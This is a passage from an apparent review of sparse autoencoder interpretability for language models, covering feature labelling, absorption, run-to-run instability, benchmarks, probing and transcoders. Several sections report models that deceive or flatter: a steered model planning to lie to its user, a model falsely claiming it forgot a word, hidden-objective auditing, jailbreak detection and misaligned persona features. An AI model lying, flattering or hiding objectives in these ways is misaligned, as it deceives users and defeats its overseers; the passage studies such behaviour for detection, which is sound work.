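This kind of investigation takes too long for millions of features. In Bricken and colleagues' study of the one-layer model, one researcher scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The 14-point scale covered how well the texts and promoted tokens fitted an interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how confident he was in it. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. But he could score only a small sample of the dictionary.

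In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2, and others soon used the same idea to label the features in dictionaries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open version for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they take 40 passages of 32 tokens each, mark the active tokens and list their strengths. They give these to a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which writes a short description of the feature. They estimate that labelling a million features costs $200, but expect poor labels for features that depend on longer passages.

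The labels also need testing. In the original test, simulation, a model sees only the label and some new text, and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Paulo and colleagues object that simulation usually concentrates on passages where the feature is active, although a sparse feature is inactive on nearly all text. They propose several cheaper tests that ask whether a label can separate active passages from inactive ones:

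| Test | Task | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Measure how much the label helps a model predict the passage | Not reported | 0.34 |
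| Embedding | Compare a vector for the label with a vector for the passage | $50 | 0.32 |

The costs of the first three tests assume that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model does the testing. The human ratings cover 81 labels.

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes in labels. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" in mathematical text, and the label is just "the word 'the'". The label would do well on fuzzing, because the marked token is "the" in the correctly marked passages. It would do badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the", whether or not it is mathematical.

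The scores vary a lot between features. Paulo and colleagues list labels for eight features active on a randomly chosen sentence, with detection scores from 0.63 to 0.95, where guessing would give about 0.5. The highest-scoring label is for feminine third-person pronouns and nouns, and the lowest-scoring is a vague description of verbs that indicate "necessity, ability, preparedness, or opportunity".

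They also find that labels written from only the top passages miss many weak activations, though these labels are short and exclude inactive passages well. Labels written from passages sampled across the whole range of activations cover more, but are sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that uses only top passages would not detect this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a stronger labelling model than Llama, but its labels scored about the same, and both models' labels scored close to a human's. However, the researchers had not tuned their prompts for Claude.

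Some features score badly because their input is the wrong place to look. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it, and its detection score is only 0.6. For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They generate text with and without steering, and measure how much more probable the label becomes to a second model after it reads the steered text:

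score = average of [log *p*(label | steered text) − log *p*(label | normal text)]

Intervention scores are compared only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, because a very strong intervention can make any feature's effect obvious. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a low score on the usual tests does not prove that a feature is meaningless. Bricken and colleagues had earlier run a simpler check on output, in which a model used labels written from activations to judge whether a feature or neuron promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

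*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the tests harder by adding passages on which the feature is inactive but one with a similar direction is active. "San Francisco landmarks" might pass as a label for the bridge feature when the other passages are random text, but it should fail when they include passages about Alcatraz. The paper also has two models from different developers write labels, and each model tests only the other's.

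Other researchers label features with an agent, a language model that forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, instead of making a single attempt. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), labels revised up to four times were consistently better than the same model's first attempts. The first label for one feature was about technology and troubleshooting, but revision showed that the feature mainly responds to informal French. For another feature, the agent did not settle on a single label, which is useful to know because a one-shot labeller always supplies one. These results only compare labels with each other, so they do not establish how accurate the better labels are. *From Input to Output* (2026) also uses an agent, but its labels describe both what activates a feature and what the feature then causes.

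### Which concepts have a feature

Templeton and colleagues used automatic labels to survey the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for people such as Rosalind Franklin and Margaret Thatcher, for countries, for elements of programming syntax, and for positions in a list, regardless of what the list contains. The features around one for immunology formed separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines, with a cluster for legal immunity farther away.

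"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether its feature dictionaries covered particular concepts. For each concept, the model processed a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and Claude labeled the five features most active on the last token. A person then judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

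Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it came up in the training text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, the chance of finding a feature rose along an S-shaped curve as the concept became more common, passing 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A concept that comes up once in 6 million tokens would therefore probably have a feature in the largest dictionary, which has nearly 12 million live features, but not in the two smaller ones, which have at most about 2.7 million. To include a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live features.

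The frequencies are approximate because they come from searches for a single word, and a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. It is also unclear whether the dictionaries' training data or the model's matters, since both learned from similar text. A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Even so, Templeton and colleagues think that they may be orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding them all with their method would take more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

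### Deception, bias and flattery

The dictionaries also contain features for lying, manipulation, power-seeking, racist claims, biological weapons and flattery. Several change the model's behaviour when researchers steer them. With a feature for flattery set to five times its maximum, the model told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that he was an unmatched genius. With a feature for secrecy set to the same level, its written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. A feature for awareness of gender bias made it complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" and then discuss the stereotype.

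Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of these features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things, and a model trained on many stories of betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal. Anthropic likewise says the flattery feature means that Claude could flatter users, not that it will.

An active feature may reflect the topic of a text rather than the model's intentions or its view of itself. Templeton and colleagues label one feature "treacherous turns", a term from AI safety for a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. The texts that activate it most strongly include complaints about a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition and about a platform that adds advertisements once it dominates the market. The feature responds to text about betrayal, and it would presumably be active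 if the model were summarising a novel with a traitor in it. When users ask the model about itself, features for ghosts and for dangerous self-aware AI become active. The model may be using them to explain that it has no feelings, or that its training was meant to make it harmless.

Templeton and colleagues think it more useful to ask when such features are active. In one test, they asked the model to forget a word. It could not do so while the word remained in its input, but it replied that it had. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. A feature for honesty had a similar effect. The test used a single prompt, chosen because it reliably produced a false answer, and the feature they noticed was labelled for dilemmas rather than deception.

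## Judging whether a dictionary is sound and useful

Researchers learn little about a dictionary by checking the label of a single feature, because even a dictionary with thousands of well-labeled features can divide up the model's activity in a way that has little to do with how the model works. They have no list of the model's real concepts to check against, so they look for particular faults and compare dictionaries with simpler tools on practical tasks.

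### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, such as one "San Francisco" feature into eleven, and sometimes this adds detail. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that is active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise and can be combined into a detector for the letter.

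But splitting a feature can also lower the training loss when the data contain no finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2025) drew artificial activation vectors from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so that a perfect dictionary would have two features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, even when the sparsity penalty was fairly strong. More features presumably allow a closer fit to the random scatter inside each cluster. So a split in a larger dictionary is not in itself evidence that the model makes the finer distinction.

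Makelov and colleagues also found feature splitting in GPT-2 that was hard to interpret. In a task about sentences with two names, at least ten features together represented a fact about the names' position that has only two possible values. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning.

### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the texts it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues show that the sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" can activate in place of the feature for "starts with S".

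Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a unit vector **s** and the word "short" along a unit vector **w** at right angles to it, each at strength 1. The activation vector is **s** for "sun" and **s** + **w** for "short". A dictionary with the directions **s** and **w** rebuilds both vectors exactly. On "short", both features have an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ.

A different dictionary has a lower loss. Its general feature keeps the decoder direction **s** but has the encoder vector **s** − **w**. The dot product of this encoder vector with the vector for "sun" is 1, as before, but with the vector for "short" it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the general feature is inactive there. The specific feature now has the decoder direction (**s** + **w**)/√2 and rebuilds the vector for "short" by itself with an activation of √2. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty on "short"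 has fallen from 2λ to about 1.41λ. A penalty on L0 would fall by half. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "starts with S" feature fails to activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial model of four concepts whose directions were all at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, an autoencoder with four features recovered them perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general one. Superposition did not cause this, because the directions did not overlap.

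To look for absorption in a real model, they needed an independent way to tell which tokens the model represents as starting with S, so they trained a linear probe on activation vectors with known labels. For an activation vector **x**, the probe computes **p** · **x** + *c*, where **p** and *c* are learned, and converts the result into a probability that the concept is present. A probe resembles the encoder of a single feature, but a person chooses the concept in advance and supplies the labelled examples.

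One feature at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on every token starting with S and on no others. But it was not active on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. That feature's direction had a component along the probe's direction about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream.

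Ablation showed that this component mattered. Shi and colleagues report that ablating the "short" feature reduced the correct letter's lead over the average of the other letters by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they first removed the component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest of the feature had little effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their absorption rate is the share of tokens, among those the probe classifies correctly, on which none of the general features is active and one other feature clearly supplies the letter. The average rate reached about 0.35 in some dictionaries and was higher in larger and sparser ones. These figures depend on thresholds set by hand and cover only the first letters of words. The measure also misses cases in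 which several features absorb a concept together, so it probably understates the problem.

A person who reads the top texts of an absorbed feature will not notice anything wrong, because the feature is active only where it should be. This matters most for monitoring, because a feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on the very kinds of deception that have a narrower feature in the dictionary.

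Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging. When an autoencoder has too few features for all the concepts, it can lower its error by merging concepts that tend to occur together. A larger dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, reduces absorption because the general features have to reconstruct activations without the specific ones.

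### Different runs, different features

Dictionary training starts from random weights. If a dictionary uncovers the model's own concepts, the starting weights should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on a small model, Pythia 160M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed.

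The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers had to pair them across the two dictionaries. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features passed. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

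Training more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run would find.

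Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and it was higher for autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the features in one GPT-2 dictionary had a close match in another, but those dictionaries had only 3,072 features. The newer designs remove shrinkage, but their features appear to be less repeatable.

A 2026 result makes the disagreement between runs look less damaging. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable features had weak effects individually, but as a group they tended to occupy the same few dimensions in every run. On this account, different runs find the same region of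 the activation space but represent it with different axes, so the label of an unstable feature still describes only one run.

Leask and colleagues asked more generally whether features could be canonical units, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They took features from a large dictionary that were unlike any in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This lowered the reconstruction error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. About four of its units per direction explained 55% of the variance. Chanin and colleagues cite the example of a feature for Einstein that breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

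Sparsity gives a reason to expect such compounds, since one active feature for Einstein can replace three for his properties. The experiment does not settle which description the model uses, because the second autoencoder was given only the directions and nobody tested its units by intervening on the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary should be treated as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a universal list. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than the hope that a dictionary could be a complete inventory.

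### The part that no feature explains

Some of each activation vector is missing from the reconstruction, and it is unclear how much of this a larger dictionary could recover. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to dictionaries of different sizes:

fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × *n*^(−0.317)

where *n* is the number of features. By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with 64 times as many leaves about 22%. However large the dictionary, the fraction never falls below 18.6%. This floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, and it applies to this kind of autoencoder rather than to every possible method.

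The errors are also systematic. Engels and colleagues could predict 70 to 95% of the variation in the squared size of the error using a linear formula on the original activation vector. Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Neither result would be likely if the errors were just noise.

One possible reason is that rare concepts have no feature yet. Another is that some of the model's activity may be dense, with many components active on every token, so a sparse description would not suit it. Curved arrangements such as the circle of weekdays may also contribute. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Shi and colleagues found that dictionaries spread such curves over many features, each active on a small stretch.

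### Tests that random directions can pass

Interpretable features are weaker evidence for a dictionary than they seem, because people are good at finding patterns. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT, an earlier language model. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the top sentences for almost any direction will have something in common.

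The same concern applies to whole dictionaries. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that their automatic labelling scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A random network still passes on information about its input tokens, and a feature that detects a particular word is easy to label.

Tests with known answers give a very different result. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on transformers that had learned chess from game records, and measured how well individual features matched facts about the board. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a random transformer. So the dictionaries did pick up something the model had learned. But linear probes scored 0.98, which means most of the information was available and the dictionaries failed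 to isolate it.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the dictionary instead. They kept its encoder or decoder at random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from them, and trained the rest. Shi and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | Trained dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labelling | 0.90 | 0.87 |
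| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that training found the right directions. However, some of the weights in the partly random dictionaries did adapt to the model. These dictionaries also fell further behind the trained ones when a detector could use five features. In the two-name task, a dictionary with a random decoder gave much worse control over GPT-2's answers than a trained one.

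Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) provide newer evidence that the learned directions matter. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, they tested whether the effects of individual features add up. On each prompt, they removed many different combinations of the 16 most active features and measured how the model's output changed. They then tried to predict these changes by adding up a separate effect for each feature. As a control, they repeated this after rotating the 16 contributions into other directions in the same space, keeping their sum the same.

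They did this for six tasks in each of three models, and the learned features gave more predictable results in all 18 cases. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, adding the separate effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the learned features and 12% with the rotated directions. This difference is hard to explain if the learned features' directions are arbitrary, though it does not prove that the features are the model's own units.

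### SAEBench and the limits of reconstruction error

SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), brings many of these tests together. It covers more than 200 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with seven designs, three sizes and six levels of sparsity. Its eight scores include the absorption rate and measures of how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, how well language models can label its features, how well a few features detect a known concept, and how well researchers can change one concept without disturbing others.

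The scores often rank dictionaries differently. When dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and automatic labelling improved for every design, but absorption got worse for every design except Matryoshka. Among the largest dictionaries, a Matryoshka design came first on five of the eight scores, but its reconstruction was only average for its sparsity, so choosing by reconstruction error would have meant picking a different one.

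Experiments with artificial data show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 features. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among their features. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the failure is not inevitable. In a real model, however, researchers don't know the true directions, so they couldn't detect the failure by making the same comparison.

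Even a correct direction is no use if the encoder fails to activate the feature. In another artificial test, by Bal (2026), a well-trained dictionary had close matches for 22 concepts, but for 2 of them the matching feature never activated when the concept was present. In a poorer dictionary, this happened for as many as 17 concepts.

Reconstruction error also gives weight to whatever varies most, whether or not it affects the output. At one point in a model that Braun and colleagues (2024) studied, the direction with the most variance had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features for that direction, while one they trained to preserve the model's output used two.

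Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench tests and found that repeating a test on the same dictionary could change the score by 0.2% to 23%, depending on the test. In a comparison with three training seeds, only 7 of 34 versions of the tests could tell different designs apart better than chance. Chanin recommends against using two of the tests for separating concepts, one of which ranked a dictionary made of true directions, with exact activations, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Small differences in scores on the remaining tests mean little unless researchers train and test each design several times.

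### Detecting a concept that researchers already have in mind

A dictionary that divides activations into meaningful concepts, even imperfectly, should help with practical tasks. Detection is a natural test because linear probes take little compute and are easy to compare with.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) uses conditions that should favour dictionaries: few labelled examples, very uneven numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. A classifier that uses a few ready-made features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than an ordinary probe, which has thousands of weights to fit.

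The features did better on some individual datasets, but ordinary logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, was better on average in all four conditions. Adding dictionary-based classifiers to a combination of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. The researchers write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted the dictionaries to win, but that dictionaries repeatedly looked promising until they were compared with a stronger method.

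Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for a safety task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusal. Other prompts included a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training data.

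The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single feature could fit even the training data well. A classifier with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made dictionary research a lower priority.

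The probe may have done better because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the probe finds a useful mixture of many concepts, and the dictionary is right not to contain it. Or the model may have the concept and the dictionary missed it. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who replied to the post, argues that even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten the probe, because it was never clear that classifiers based on a few concepts generalise better. Another reader objected that the probe has an unfair advantage because it learns the concept exactly as the dataset defines it, and the model's own concept may be slightly different.

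These objections are reasonable, but they do not fully explain the result. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the reconstructed vectors, with no limit on the number of features. It did worse on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original vectors, so the dictionary had lost some information about harmful intent, regardless of how the model represents it.

### Steering compared with simpler methods

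Steering tests whether a feature gives useful control over the model's output. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model rates each steered answer on the presence of the concept, fluency, and how well it follows the user's instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, from 0 to 2, so a method scores zero if it fails completely on any of them. Wu and colleagues tried several steering strengths for each method and concept and kept the best.

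| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Training one direction for the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature | 0.165 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to get a direction for a concept. Researchers average the activation vectors of texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it. This method beat the dictionary feature on 58.7% of concepts, so the two are closer in performance to each other than to prompting. In a separate detection test, five methods that learn from labelled examples also did better than dictionary features. One weakness of the comparison is that the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B came from the base model, while the benchmark used the conversation-tuned version.

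Dictionaries steered poorly in AxBench partly because it chose features by their automatic labels, which can miss a feature's effect. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose the features instead, dictionary steering scored close to fine-tuning with LoRA, a way of retraining a model that takes little compute. It still did worse than prompting. Choosing features this way also gives up one of the main advantages of dictionaries, which is that they don't need labelled examples. Anyone who has such examples could use them to compute a difference in means instead.

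Individual features can still have large effects. In an experiment Anthropic described in November 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice set. When the researchers added a harmful intention to the prompts, accuracy fell to 48.1% because the model began to refuse. Setting one refusal feature to a negative value brought accuracy back to 93%. The report gives no broad measurement of what else the intervention changed. A selected success such as this is also compatible with a low average over 500 concepts.

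### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

The comparisons with probes all begin with a concept that a person has chosen. Peng and colleagues (2025) recommend a different use for dictionaries in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label. Dictionary training needs no labels, so researchers can look through the features for concepts they didn't expect.

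Smith and colleagues unexpectedly found a flaw in their own data by using a dictionary. Their harmless and harmful prompts came from different datasets, and one of the features that best separated the two represented question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training their classifiers, so the linear probe that later outperformed the dictionary also benefited from this cleanup. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem with probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages on which it scored highest.

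Marks and colleagues used features to repair a classifier that was meant to predict a person's profession from a short biography. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers identified 67 features that affected the classifier's answer in Pythia 70M, and a person read them all and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random features made no difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%.

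Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also does well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it seemed, and he is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. But he still thinks the main point holds, which is that the researchers removed the influence of gender without any examples in which gender failed to predict profession. For some problems, such examples may be very hard to collect. For instance, it may be difficult to distinguish a model that outputs what it believes from one that outputs what its user believes if both give the same answers on all the available data.

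The most direct test of discovery is a 2025 auditing experiment by Marks and other researchers. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included dictionary features, attempts to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. This shows that investigators can use features to find something they were not told about. However, Marks says that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a good alternative. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary was necessary, although investigators without the training data could not have used semantic search on it.

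OpenAI's work on "persona features", also from 2025, is a stronger case. Models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared feature activations before and after fine-tuning and found several features connected with misaligned characters. Steering one of them, which they associated with a toxic persona, had a particularly strong effect on the behaviour. They could have trained a probe once they knew what to look for, but they got that idea from the dictionary.

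Comparing two models can also produce false discoveries. Anthropic researchers trained a single dictionary on the activations of two models together and found features that seemed to belong to only one of them. A follow-up in 2025 traced some of these to the training loss, which was lower when a feature was assigned to one model than when it was shared. With a different penalty, the exclusive features disappeared. The researchers then set aside a small group of shared features and gave them a lower penalty. This removed much of the distortion and still isolated the difference in behaviour they expected to find.

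## Building a stand-in for the model out of features

Even a dictionary of sound, well-labelled features describes the model's state at only one point in its computation. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might find a Texas feature active in an early layer and an Austin feature active in a later one. The dictionaries for those layers don't describe the steps in between, many of which run through MLPs.

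### Why MLPs get in the way

A feature's direction usually involves many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs. A feature's effect on a later one therefore depends on what else is active, so it can differ between prompts even when the feature is equally strong in both. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1.5), where *a* and *b* are the activations of two features. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the output is zero, and removing the first feature changes nothing. If both are 1, the output is 0.5, and removing the first feature reduces it to zero.

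An experiment on a single prompt therefore gives limited information about the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imagine a test in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The test doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without activating the later one.

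### Circuits from autoencoder features

One early approach kept the autoencoders and accepted that the measured effects would hold only for the prompts used. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia 70M, a very small open model. They then looked for the features that affect a particular choice, such as whether "is" or "are" should follow "The teacher". (The repair of the profession classifier used the same method.)

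Measuring a feature's effect exactly requires running the model on "The teacher" with the feature set to its activation on "The teachers", then checking how much the log-probabilities of "is" and "are" change. This takes a separate run for each feature, which is too slow for a whole model. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for all features.

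The approximation can go wrong wherever a neuron switches on or off. In the example with *a* and *b* both at 1, the gradient with respect to *a* is 1, so the method predicts that removing the first feature will lower the output by 1. The output actually falls by only 0.5, from 0.5 to 0. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for most of the model but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the old and new values. In the example, the gradient is 1 while *a* is above 0.5 and 0 below that, so averaging over many points gives the true effect of 0.5.

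The dictionaries also missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activation vectors. Marks and colleagues kept the missing part of each vector as an error term, so the features and errors together still reproduce the original model. They measured the effects of the errors as well.

To test a circuit, the researchers set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison makes the features look better than they should, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

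One circuit handled sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" rather than the nearer "managers". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help carry the information about the subject to the end of the clause. Together they form a plausible algorithm that nobody had specified in advance. But the researchers cut the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and these nodes accounted for only 21% of the model's performance.

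### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues changed what the second network learns. An autoencoder takes in a vector and rebuilds the same vector. A transcoder takes in the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the vector that comes out. As in a ReLU autoencoder, each feature has an activation *f*ᵢ, an encoder vector **e**ᵢ and a decoder direction **d**ᵢ. Only the first term of the loss is different, because it compares the prediction with the MLP's true output:

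loss = ‖MLP(**x**) − predicted output‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

A transcoder is a wide MLP in which few neurons are active at a time, so it can replace the original MLP. Shi and colleagues class it as a functional-replacement method because it reconstructs a computation as well as activations.

Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, the connections between features are much simpler. If feature *i* is in an earlier layer than feature *j*, its direct contribution to feature *j* at the same token, before *j*'s own threshold, is

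*f*ᵢ × (**d**ᵢ · **e**ⱼ)

The first factor, feature *i*'s activation, depends on the prompt. The second is a virtual weight, which is computed from the transcoders' learned parameters and is the same on every prompt. If the virtual weight is 0.4, feature *i* contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.4 when its activation is 1. The model is still nonlinear, but the nonlinearity now applies to one feature at a time. Contributions from other positions also pass through attention heads, whose attention weights Dunefsky and colleagues treat as fixed for the prompt.

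Because virtual weights don't depend on a prompt, researchers can learn about a feature without reading any text that activates it. The simplest way is to take the dot product of its encoder vector with every token's embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the tokens with the highest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

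Dunefsky and colleagues turned this into a blind test. For one feature in a later layer of GPT-2, they traced contributions backwards without looking at any of the text. The contributing features responded to a semicolon at the current position and to a year, a surname and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations, then checked the texts that activated it most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than an explanation written after reading the texts, though it covers only a handful of features.

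They also studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In the MLP that matters most for this task, keeping only a few features preserved much more of the behaviour than keeping only a few neurons. Each of the most important features responds to a certain range of years and promotes the years after it. The advantage over neurons disappeared when they added the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally. Even the whole transcoder did not match the original MLP.

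Transcoders seem to offer these advantages without producing worse features. The researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features in Pythia 410M to be interpretable, without knowing which network each feature came from. In all three models they tried, transcoders preserved next-token predictions at least as well as autoencoders at a given sparsity. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the autoencoders.

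### Letting a feature write to later layers

If every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears many times. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer, and each part of the model rescales the vector before reading it. A contribution of fixed size therefore counts for less in later layers, and the model has to keep strengthening it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a chain of seven steps in which every feature represented Copenhagen. A researcher has to read every feature in such a chain to learn very little, and if one layer's transcoder lacks the feature, the chain has a gap.

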